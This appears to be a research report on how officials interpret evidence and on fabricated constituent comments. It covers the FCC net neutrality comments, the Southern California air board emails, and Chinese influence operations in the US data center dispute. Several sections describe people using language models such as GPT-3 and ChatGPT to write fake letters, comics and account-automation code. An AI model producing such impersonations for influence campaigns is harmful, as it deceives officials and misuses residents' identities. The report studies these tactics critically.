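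When the table was about a skin cream, 65% of the staff read it correctly. When the same numbers were about the minimum wage and the incomes of the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Compared with neutral colleagues, staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to see when the data went against the minimum wage, and staff who least wanted equal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to see when the data supported it. Views about equality had no such effect on how staff read the skin cream table.

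These political effects are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics. Some of that gap may have arisen because the minimum wage question had a more complicated description. Economists did better on both versions, so training helps, but it didn't remove the difference between topics.

Two remedies have had mixed results. Banuri and colleagues asked 81 British aid economists to answer alone in the morning and then in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Christensen and Moynihan instead required Danish local politicians and members of the public to justify their answers about information on schools and care for the elderly. Having to give reasons reduced bias among the public, but politicians were more resistant. Among voters, the requirement helped those most interested in politics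 the most, so the researchers suspect that political life teaches people to stick to their positions.

By contrast, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the Brazilian officials interpreted studies to suit their existing beliefs. Programmes for young children may divide people less than private schools do, and the Brazilian officials received a single clear number instead of a table to work through. The Danish and British studies therefore apply best to contested questions with data that take work to interpret. Many AI questions are like this, such as whether a data center will raise electricity bills.

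The Danish result suggests that officials read evidence better when they like where it leads. They would then easily accept a false report that suits them, but might misread the true report that corrects it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments followed a false report with a correction.

### Whether officials notice weak evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether officials give less weight to small or imprecise studies, as a careful reader would. Their 400 respondents came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each respondent described what they expected a school programme to achieve, saw some results, and then described their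 expectations again.

The standard of comparison is a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

The weight k equals v/(v + s), where v is the variance of the person's own estimate (a measure of how unsure they are) and s is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study reports 4. If the study is as precise as the official's estimate, k is 0.5 and the official should revise the estimate to 3. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide, s is four times as large, k falls to 0.2, and the official should revise the estimate only to 2.4.

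Vivalt and Coville found that people departed from the rule in two ways. They gave more weight to results above their expectations than to results equally far below them, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. In a simulation with six new studies, these habits led a typical respondent to expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under the rule. The respondent was also overconfident, with a range of likely values 31% narrower than it should have been. Neither error disappeared even with nearly 50 studies.

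Neglect of confidence intervals is the weaker of the two findings, because it was statistically significant in only some analyses. The answers were also noisy. Only 55% implied a weight between 0 and 1, and in the rest people moved away from the study's result or went past it. Some may have struggled with the sliders that recorded their answers. Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news in Brazil, although their test wasn't very precise.

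Results were more encouraging when people made decisions about money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 people to divide real funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more, so they noticed that the evidence was imprecise and responded sensibly.

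People also came closer to the rule when they saw the number of participants in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, but Hjort and colleagues calculate that they should have given size even more weight. The officials did not distinguish between studies from the United States and studies from developing countries, even though Brazil's circumstances are closer to those of some of these countries than others.

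An official can notice that a result is imprecise without noticing that it is false. A confidence interval measures how far chance might have moved a result, but it can't be used to check whether anyone ran the study. An official who used sample sizes perfectly would give extra weight to a fabricated study that claimed 50,000 participants. Including sample sizes in summaries helps honest readers, but it also shows fabricators which number to inflate.

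Wording can sway officials even when every figure is correct. Banuri and colleagues described two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Only 22% of staff chose the gamble, but 65% chose it when the researchers described the same treatments by how many people would die. The two versions weren't perfectly equivalent, because the first didn't say outright that the people not saved would die. The researchers argue that this difference should have made the gamble more attractive in the first version. Discussion in pairs didn't reduce the effect.

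Experiments on AI-written material have so far not tested whether officials would spot errors in it. *GenAI*, a study of Italian policymakers, examines whether officials want AI to help summarise research. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested ordinary readers, who gave their opinion of a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 and then read a message about it. Telling them that an "expert AI model" wrote the message didn't make it less persuasive. If officials react the same way, labelling a briefing as AI-written would not make them more cautious about it.

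Only one of these experiments, which sent legislators AI-written letters, tested how officials respond to material that is not what it appears to be. A direct test would give legislative staff briefings, some with planted errors, and record which errors they caught and which changed their advice. The researchers would have to correct the errors before anyone acted on them, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

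### Misreading what constituents want

Officials also need evidence about public opinion, and they are often wrong about it. For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 survey responses from US politicians in 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported various policies, and the researchers compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. On some issues, such as gun control, the error exceeded 20 percentage points. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that constituents opposed it by three to one.

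Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives, and especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. If this explains politicians' errors about public opinion, they can get a false picture of the public from letters that are all genuine. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show that the contact caused the errors.

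Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, note that politicians in many countries make the same kind of error, and that later research did not support skewed contact as the explanation. They also show that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. In their experiment, 788 Canadian municipal politicians each placed the average constituent on a left-right scale and drew how all their constituents were spread along it. The error was half as large when measured from the drawings.

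The drawings also showed that politicians tended to think first of constituents whose views were close to their own, which suggests that they partly project their opinions onto the public. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describes research that found the same habit among unelected policy elites. Officials who make this mistake can misjudge the public even without a misleading letter, though a letter that agrees with them may be especially easy to believe.

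Whether or not contact from constituents contributes to these errors, it can change votes. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls, or a single opinion poll, changed how legislators voted. Anyone able to fabricate calls could easily produce a few dozen.

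## Fabricated public comments and constituent letters

Messages from constituents carry weight because officials assume they are genuine. Several US campaigns have exploited that trust by sending comments in the names of people who never wrote them. The best-documented cases concern internet rules and gas heaters, not AI, but officials accept comments on AI in much the same way.

### How a comment reaches a vote

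When a US agency proposes a rule, it invites written comments. Some go into a docket, a public file that anyone can read. Others go straight to the officials who will vote, and outsiders can see those only by requesting them under a public records law. Staff sort the comments, count how many are for and against, and summarise the arguments. Before they vote, the officials may read the summary, a few of the comments or only the totals.

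Public commenters have to prove very little about themselves. California's state agencies must accept statements from any interested person, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public comment. The campaign group Oakland Privacy told the committee that people can address a local board without using their real names.

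Fabricated messages probably do most of their damage when they are counted, because people who see only a total, such as "20,000 against", don't see the strange letters that might make them suspicious.

People use "fake comment" for several different things. A comment is fabricated if it comes from an invented resident or uses a real resident's name without permission. A form letter that a supporter agreed to sign is not fabricated, and neither is a letter that a resident asked an AI tool to write. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications and drafts objections for people who want to oppose them. It could easily flood a planning office, but the objections would be sincere.

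Some letters are harder to classify because a real person can endorse a letter even though the experiences in it are fictional. In 2026 a group campaigning for a media merger used AI to write letters for its supporters. After a journalist at The Contrarian tried the tool, the group's spokesperson conceded that the test had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said that new safeguards would stop the system from inventing personal details.

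### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that about 18 million of them were fake.

Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, as Axios reported in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per comment. The coalition hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers, to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the comments instead.

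Internal documents show that the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to Fortune (2021). James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded they had not broken New York law, though she criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, as Next TV reported in *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

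The other side also had fake comments, and the fakes alone would have suggested a closely divided public. About 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and a single college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student used an automated script and nearly matched a campaign that cost millions of dollars.

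The fake comments were crude. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of all submissions. The FCC repealed the rules, and James published her findings more than three years later, so Kreps and Kriner seem too generous when they write that the government foiled the attempt because the repetition was so easy to detect. But there is no proof that the comments caused the repeal, which Pai had announced before most of them arrived.

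### The Southern California air board, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have had to raise heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, or pay fees on the extra gas appliances they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 the board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

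Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech republished the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

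Klink and CiviClick boasted about the campaign in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, so nobody disputes that CiviClick ran it. In the article, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people in its database. If so, about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine emails.

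It is much less clear whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff found some of the messages disturbing. One message thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, although a platform that sends letters for willing supporters could produce the same pattern.

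The staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about the message sent in their name.

Later accounts of this check are less precise. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* puts the number of people contacted at roughly 175. The agency counted three people who disowned their messages, but the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, wrote in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* that "several" had, and associations of California cities and counties told the state legislature that "many" had.

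Five replies, three of them reporting a fake, are too few to estimate what share of the emails was fake. The false share of the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who stayed silent had really sent their emails, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply than people who have nothing to report. But a fabricated comment may also carry an address that nobody reads, which would bias the result the other way. The district was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

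The role of AI is also uncertain. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club is highly sceptical of the denial. The district has not concluded that AI wrote the emails. For the board, whether the named senders consented matters more than who or what wrote the emails, because a letter in the name of someone who never agreed to it is equally false whether a person or a language model wrote it.

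### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Evan George, who works at an environmental law centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, watched the meeting online. He recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes.

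Klink claimed that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant gains from saying that a campaign worked, and the claim appeared in what was effectively an advertisement.

The board had other reasons to vote no. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor, Bill Essayli, had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many of them objected to the cost. George thought all the speakers he saw were real people, so Rodriguez may have heard from actual constituents who were angry. Nobody has established how at least two members would have voted without the emails, which would be necessary to show that the emails decided the outcome.

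Even if every email was genuine, the total was a poor measure of public opinion. One side recruited all 20,000 senders, and they made up only about 0.1% of the district's population.

### The Bay Area and the calls for an investigation

The evidence of impersonation is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering several air pollution rules. An industry group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to email members of the air district's board. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. According to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the 85 used people's names without their consent. One resident, Anthony Clewis, said the letter sent in his name "was forged."

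*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) also goes beyond what was confirmed in this case. It treats all 85 emails as messages that concerned locals did not write or send, although the Chronicle confirmed only 10 impersonations. The article also reports that the oil company Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, the business association behind the coalition, in the second quarter of 2026. That payment came after the emails, which the Chronicle had exposed by March. It may have supported the council's later campaigning, but the council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

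In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The council claimed victory, but, as in Los Angeles, there is no proof that the emails caused the decision.

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in spring 2026, and no findings appear to have followed. A prosecutor could demand CiviClick's and Speak4's records of who agreed to what, which would resolve much more than emailing the supposed senders again.

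Similar complaints have come from other states. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not sent them. CiviClick had helped produce that campaign too. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, August 2026) drew attention to officials in several communities who were receiving seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

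### Whether legislators can tell

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could pass as constituent mail. They asked undergraduate assistants to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on those letters and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five each, alternating between the students' letters and the model's.

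Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their reply rate was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Kreps and Kriner conclude that legislators found the AI-written letters almost as credible as the human ones. They reason that a busy legislator wouldn't answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. But an office that routinely acknowledges all its mail would reply at the same rate even if its staff noticed something odd. A reply also doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's mind.

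The student assistants, not constituents, wrote the human letters for the experiment, so it compared two kinds of fabricated letter and can't show whether legislators treat genuine mail differently. It does show that anyone fabricating letters loses very little by replacing human writers with a model.

Some of GPT-3's mistakes revealed that a letter was machine-written. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Legislators also noticed when letters lacked local details, and some represented so few people that an unfamiliar name was enough to make them suspicious. Today's models rarely make mistakes like the one in the Johnson letter, and they can easily add real street names and local news. The experiment therefore probably understates how well AI-written letters would do now, although it still helps legislators to know their constituents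 by name.

Kreps and Kriner also worry about genuine letters. In the past, a letter showed that someone cared enough to write it. If one person can produce a thousand different letters in an afternoon, a large pile is almost as likely to arrive when few constituents care as when many do, so it should barely change a legislator's mind. Because the letters differ, they would also lack the repetition that exposed the net neutrality comments.

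### Comments on AI itself

None of these cases involved fabricated comments on an AI bill, a data center permit or a federal request for views on AI, though they show that such proceedings are vulnerable. No such fabrication is known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because impersonation is usually discovered only when someone contacts the supposed senders.

The White House's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 responses, more than its staff could easily have checked by hand. Tran and colleagues examined the evidence cited in comments on AI but did not examine whether the named people had sent them. Many AI dockets are much smaller, so a few hundred invented comments could reverse the balance of opinion in one of them. Invented comments would matter less where staff look for new facts and arguments instead of counting comments for and against,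 because a short invented comment rarely contains either.

Data center hearings resemble the air board cases more closely. Local officials decide a contested question, companies have money at stake, and residents can email board members directly. But many residents turn up in person, which is harder to fake. George notes that hundreds attended a February 2026 hearing in Southaven, Mississippi, about gas turbines that power data centers owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

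Fear of fake comments can also harm real residents. Plummer warns that the more AI comments officials receive, the less credible all comments will become. A board that wants to approve a data center could then dismiss genuine opposition as AI-generated, another example of the liar's dividend.

Supporters of one AI law, California's SB 1159, relied on a doubtful account of fake comments. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill in February 2026 to establish that an AI system is not a "person" entitled to take part in the state's public proceedings. He told the Assembly committee that the Los Angeles Times had reported "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI", but the newspaper had written that it was unclear how the campaign used AI. The associations of cities and counties went further and wrote that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails. The committee's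 analysis included both claims but not Clevinger's denial.

The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to *SB 1159* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislative tracker. The doubtful account may not have changed the result, since the Senate had passed the bill by 38 votes to 0 and supporters had other reasons to want it. But if Clevinger is telling the truth, the comments in the bill's leading example were not written by AI, and a rule about AI systems would not have stopped them.

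## Foreign influence operations in the US data center dispute

American consultants ran the California email campaigns, but in 2026 foreign operators also posed as ordinary Americans in the dispute over data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on. Investigators found several such operations but little sign that they changed anyone's mind. Some investors and officials still blamed China for much of the opposition to data centers. Those accusations reached officials far more visibly than the foreign posts did, and some were false.

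### What officials were deciding

Counties and cities make most decisions about individual data centers because developers need their permission to build. In May 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre campus, and hundreds of people gathered to protest. Elsewhere, local governments passed moratoriums, or temporary bans on new projects. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) counted at least 54 in mid-May. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reported more than 500 by August, though the two counts may use different definitions.

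Maine's legislature passed an 18-month freeze on large data centers in April, but the governor vetoed it. New York then established the first statewide moratorium, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott said new state rules had stopped about 1,800 projects. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, while other bills dealt with how data centers connect to the grid and who pays for the upgrades.

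Polls found that most Americans opposed data centers in their own communities: 71% in a Gallup poll in May and 61% in a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August. The Pennsylvania figure was up 12 percentage points from February and March. In a YouGov survey later in August, 47% called new data centers bad for the country and 24% called them good.

The Soufan Center, a security research group, tracked discussion of data centers on X and Reddit for a year. Opposition surged in April 2026 and usually peaked after events such as reports of polluted drinking water near a Meta construction site in Georgia. This pattern is what one would expect if people were reacting to the news, but it can't rule out foreign involvement because the researchers tracked what people posted about, not who ran the accounts.

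### What the Chinese accounts posted

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a foreign operation in this dispute. OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon" and believes its operators worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

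The influence operators often started with a real news story about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high, a cost that customers eventually bear. Writing in Simplified Chinese, they asked ChatGPT for comic strips or short comments in English. The comics and comments blamed data centers for rising prices and said ordinary households would pay. Fake accounts then posted them on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to legitimate news stories.

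The operators also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins and to polish their work reports. One report described a plan to create believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and have the accounts interact so that their messages would look popular.

The news stories were about real price increases. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, had held an auction in which the price reached the maximum allowed, $333.44 per megawatt per day. Linking to such a story makes a new account look like it belongs to a worried resident, and a reader who follows the link finds nothing wrong. OpenAI says that foreign operations have long used sincerely held beliefs to build credibility. The operators lied about who they were, but much of what they shared about electricity was accurate. Removing false claims from the information an official uses would therefore have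 left many of these posts in place.

The cluster's operators also worked on topics other than data centers. They asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it refused to write personal attacks on him.

OpenAI called the second cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators asked for cartoons and short comments that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Some of the operators' language suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

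OpenAI also says this cluster was probably connected to accounts on X that had claimed since late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says the claim was entirely false. It was the clearest falsehood in the report, but it concerned OpenAI's own security rather than data centers. ChatGPT had not written those posts, so OpenAI based the connection on the accounts' behavior. The X accounts reposted the cluster's material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

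Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its original audience. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT but has to search for what they post afterwards, so the rating covers only the posts it found.

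OpenAI still considers the operations important because they show Chinese operators testing arguments against AI infrastructure. It compares them with a 2022 campaign by the Chinese network Spamouflage against a planned rare earths plant in Texas. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) takes the same view and calls for sanctions on the contractors. Failed operations can be good evidence of what China wants, but they reveal little about why Americans oppose data centers. Governments still have reason to disrupt such operations before they improve.

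### The same campaign, announced twice

On 27 August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". X did not name these accounts, say how many people saw their posts, or call any of their claims false. It also did not explain what the rest of the 200,000 accounts were doing.

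Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched a database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He looked for #capacityauction, a hashtag in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider. X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

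Linvill's search covered one hashtag, so the other 140 or so accounts may have posted more or reached someone. X could settle this by releasing the accounts' data. Renée DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms often gave outside researchers posts from accounts they had removed. The researchers could then check who the accounts imitated and whether anyone had paid attention.

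The timing also makes it hard to attribute the backlash to these posts. The posts Linvill found appeared over a few days in January, but the surge in online opposition began in April.

Some of the posts that X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, and Linvill considers the two "very, very clearly connected". A legislator who treated the announcements as independent discoveries would count at least part of one operation twice.

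People also exaggerated the story as they repeated it. DiResta notes that politicians were describing 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts attacking data centers. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the posts "misinformation". An official who read only that entry would not learn that X had disputed none of the claims.

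### State media, forgeries and content farms

Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, examined a wider range of foreign material from the first half of 2026. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes three layers: state media, covert operations and AI-generated content.

Alethea reports roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, about four a day. It presents the figure as evidence of a push against data centers, but elsewhere describes it only as a count of mentions, so the number of hostile items may be lower. The outlets included China Daily, Russia's RT and websites in the Russian-linked Portal Kombat network.

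Much of this material came from American journalism. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) traces thermal images of data centers to the US broadcaster PBS, and traces Chinese articles on electricity costs to reporting by Reuters and the New York Times. Alethea did not dispute this and told Richards that foreign actors often do not invent falsehoods, "likely because they have realized they do not need to."

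The clearest fabrications come from covert operations. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, published two false stories about a data center in Armenia. One, on a fake TechCrunch website, was about a magnitude 7.4 earthquake. The other, on an imitation of Gizmodo and under a real journalist's name, was about inadequate power. These stories were not part of the American dispute, but they show that Russian operators will lie about data centers.

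In the third layer, people in Bangladesh ran Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" that shared AI-generated images attacking data centers. A similar page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, so this layer probably reached more Americans than the accounts OpenAI banned. But Graphika, a social media analysis company, told WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages may exist only to make money. A page run for advertising revenue is not evidence of a foreign government's plan, though its images can still mislead residents.

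Graphika had followed opposition to data centers for a year. As of June, it had seen no organized campaign that it could trace to a foreign actor, apart from these pages and a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned US technology companies. It concluded that Americans were leading the online conversation.

Alethea warned that foreign activity could stall permits and make projects too unpopular to finish. When Richards asked about the effect so far, the company replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest.

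All three companies that publicized these operations have commercial interests in the subject. OpenAI needs data centers, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who also owns X. Alethea tells organizations with contested projects to assume they are already targets, which also gives them a reason to buy its services. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advises taking such research "with a pinch of salt".

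These interests affect the credibility of some findings more than others, but they don't make the findings false. OpenAI would benefit if the public blamed China for opposition to data centers, so its statement that the campaign failed is more believable than a claim of success would have been. X's silence about reach is harder to interpret.

### The case for foreign funding

Three weeks before OpenAI's report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute made a much broader accusation. The institute promotes cryptocurrency and American computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, who wrote its report, had worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company.

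Lyman describes three routes of foreign influence. Chinese and Russian state media criticize American data centers, and Lyman points out that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own data centers. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman based in Shanghai, has funded left-wing nonprofits that oppose US AI infrastructure. Foundations tied to foreign billionaires have also funded American groups, some of which signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium.

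Part of this case is sound, since the state media articles and many of the grants are public. CodePink, an anti-war group that reportedly received about a quarter of its budget from organizations in Singham's network, has campaigned against specific Meta data centers. A county board has good reason to ask who funds the groups that testify before it. Secret payments are hard to detect, and Linvill said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* that he could not rule out Chinese payments to influencers.

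The figures don't support the larger conclusion. Lyman reports that six foreign-tied charities gave more than $2 billion to US advocacy groups and that a "significant portion" now goes to organizations driving the campaign against data centers. But the report lists just over $39 million for 12 groups opposing data centers, about 2% of the $2 billion. Those groups may also work on many other issues, and the $39 million came mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors, not from China.

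Lyman also finds it suspicious that the moratorium bill followed the coalition's letter by 107 days and made similar demands. Groups write such letters to get bills introduced, so the timing would look much the same without foreign money. The state media evidence has a similar weakness. An expert quoted in *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) called it "totally normal" for English-language Chinese outlets to pick up stories from the US media.

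Lyman and Senator Tom Cotton both presented a police accusation as an established finding. Lyman cites a charge sheet in which police in Delhi called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. A charge sheet is only an accusation, but Lyman's conclusion describes the payments to an Indian outlet as "judicially identified" as Chinese. About three weeks later, Cotton wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the network's ultimate paymaster.

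Fox News reported in June that a federal grand jury was investigating alleged financial crimes by Singham (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). The investigation may reveal more about where the money came from, but it can't by itself show that the money created opposition to data centers.

Lyman acknowledges that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid, and leaves open whether the three routes are coordinated. The report also does not measure how much any of the routes changed public opinion. Showing such an effect would require evidence that opposition grew more where foreign-funded groups were active than in similar places where they weren't.

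### How the accusation reached officials

On 11 May, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in the Stratos Project, suggested on Fox News that several of the project's opponents had ties to the Chinese government. In another Fox interview, he said his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies.

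According to the nonprofit's communications director, O'Leary claimed that the group was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Tax documents don't reveal every donor, but with revenue that low, the group is unlikely to have received millions of dollars.

On 25 June O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organization or the three people he listed. Several opponents sued him and Fox News for defamation. Fox told Fortune (2026) that it had corrected the record on every program that carried his comments, and said it would fight the lawsuit.

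By then the claim had misled at least one legislator. Todd Weiler, a Utah state senator, had relied on information from O'Leary's company when he posted on 6 June that the alliance was "being partially funded with Chinese money". After O'Leary's retraction, Weiler apologized and told KSL NewsRadio, "I was duped." No American official has made a comparable admission about any of the known foreign posts.

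Federal officials and lawmakers repeated the broader theory at the same time. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". On 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing. They wrote of "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo. They cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a report by Power The Future, a group that campaigns against what it calls manufactured opposition to data centers.

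Guthrie went further in a statement that accompanied the letter, saying Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign", according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. He assumed both that someone was paying for the campaign and that its claims were false, which the committee had asked the FBI to look into.

Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department on 10 June to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". His letter's two footnotes cited the institute's report and a 2023 New York Times article about Singham. Six House members sent another request on 21 July (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They relied heavily on the same institute and also cited OpenAI, but did not mention that OpenAI had found no meaningful spread.

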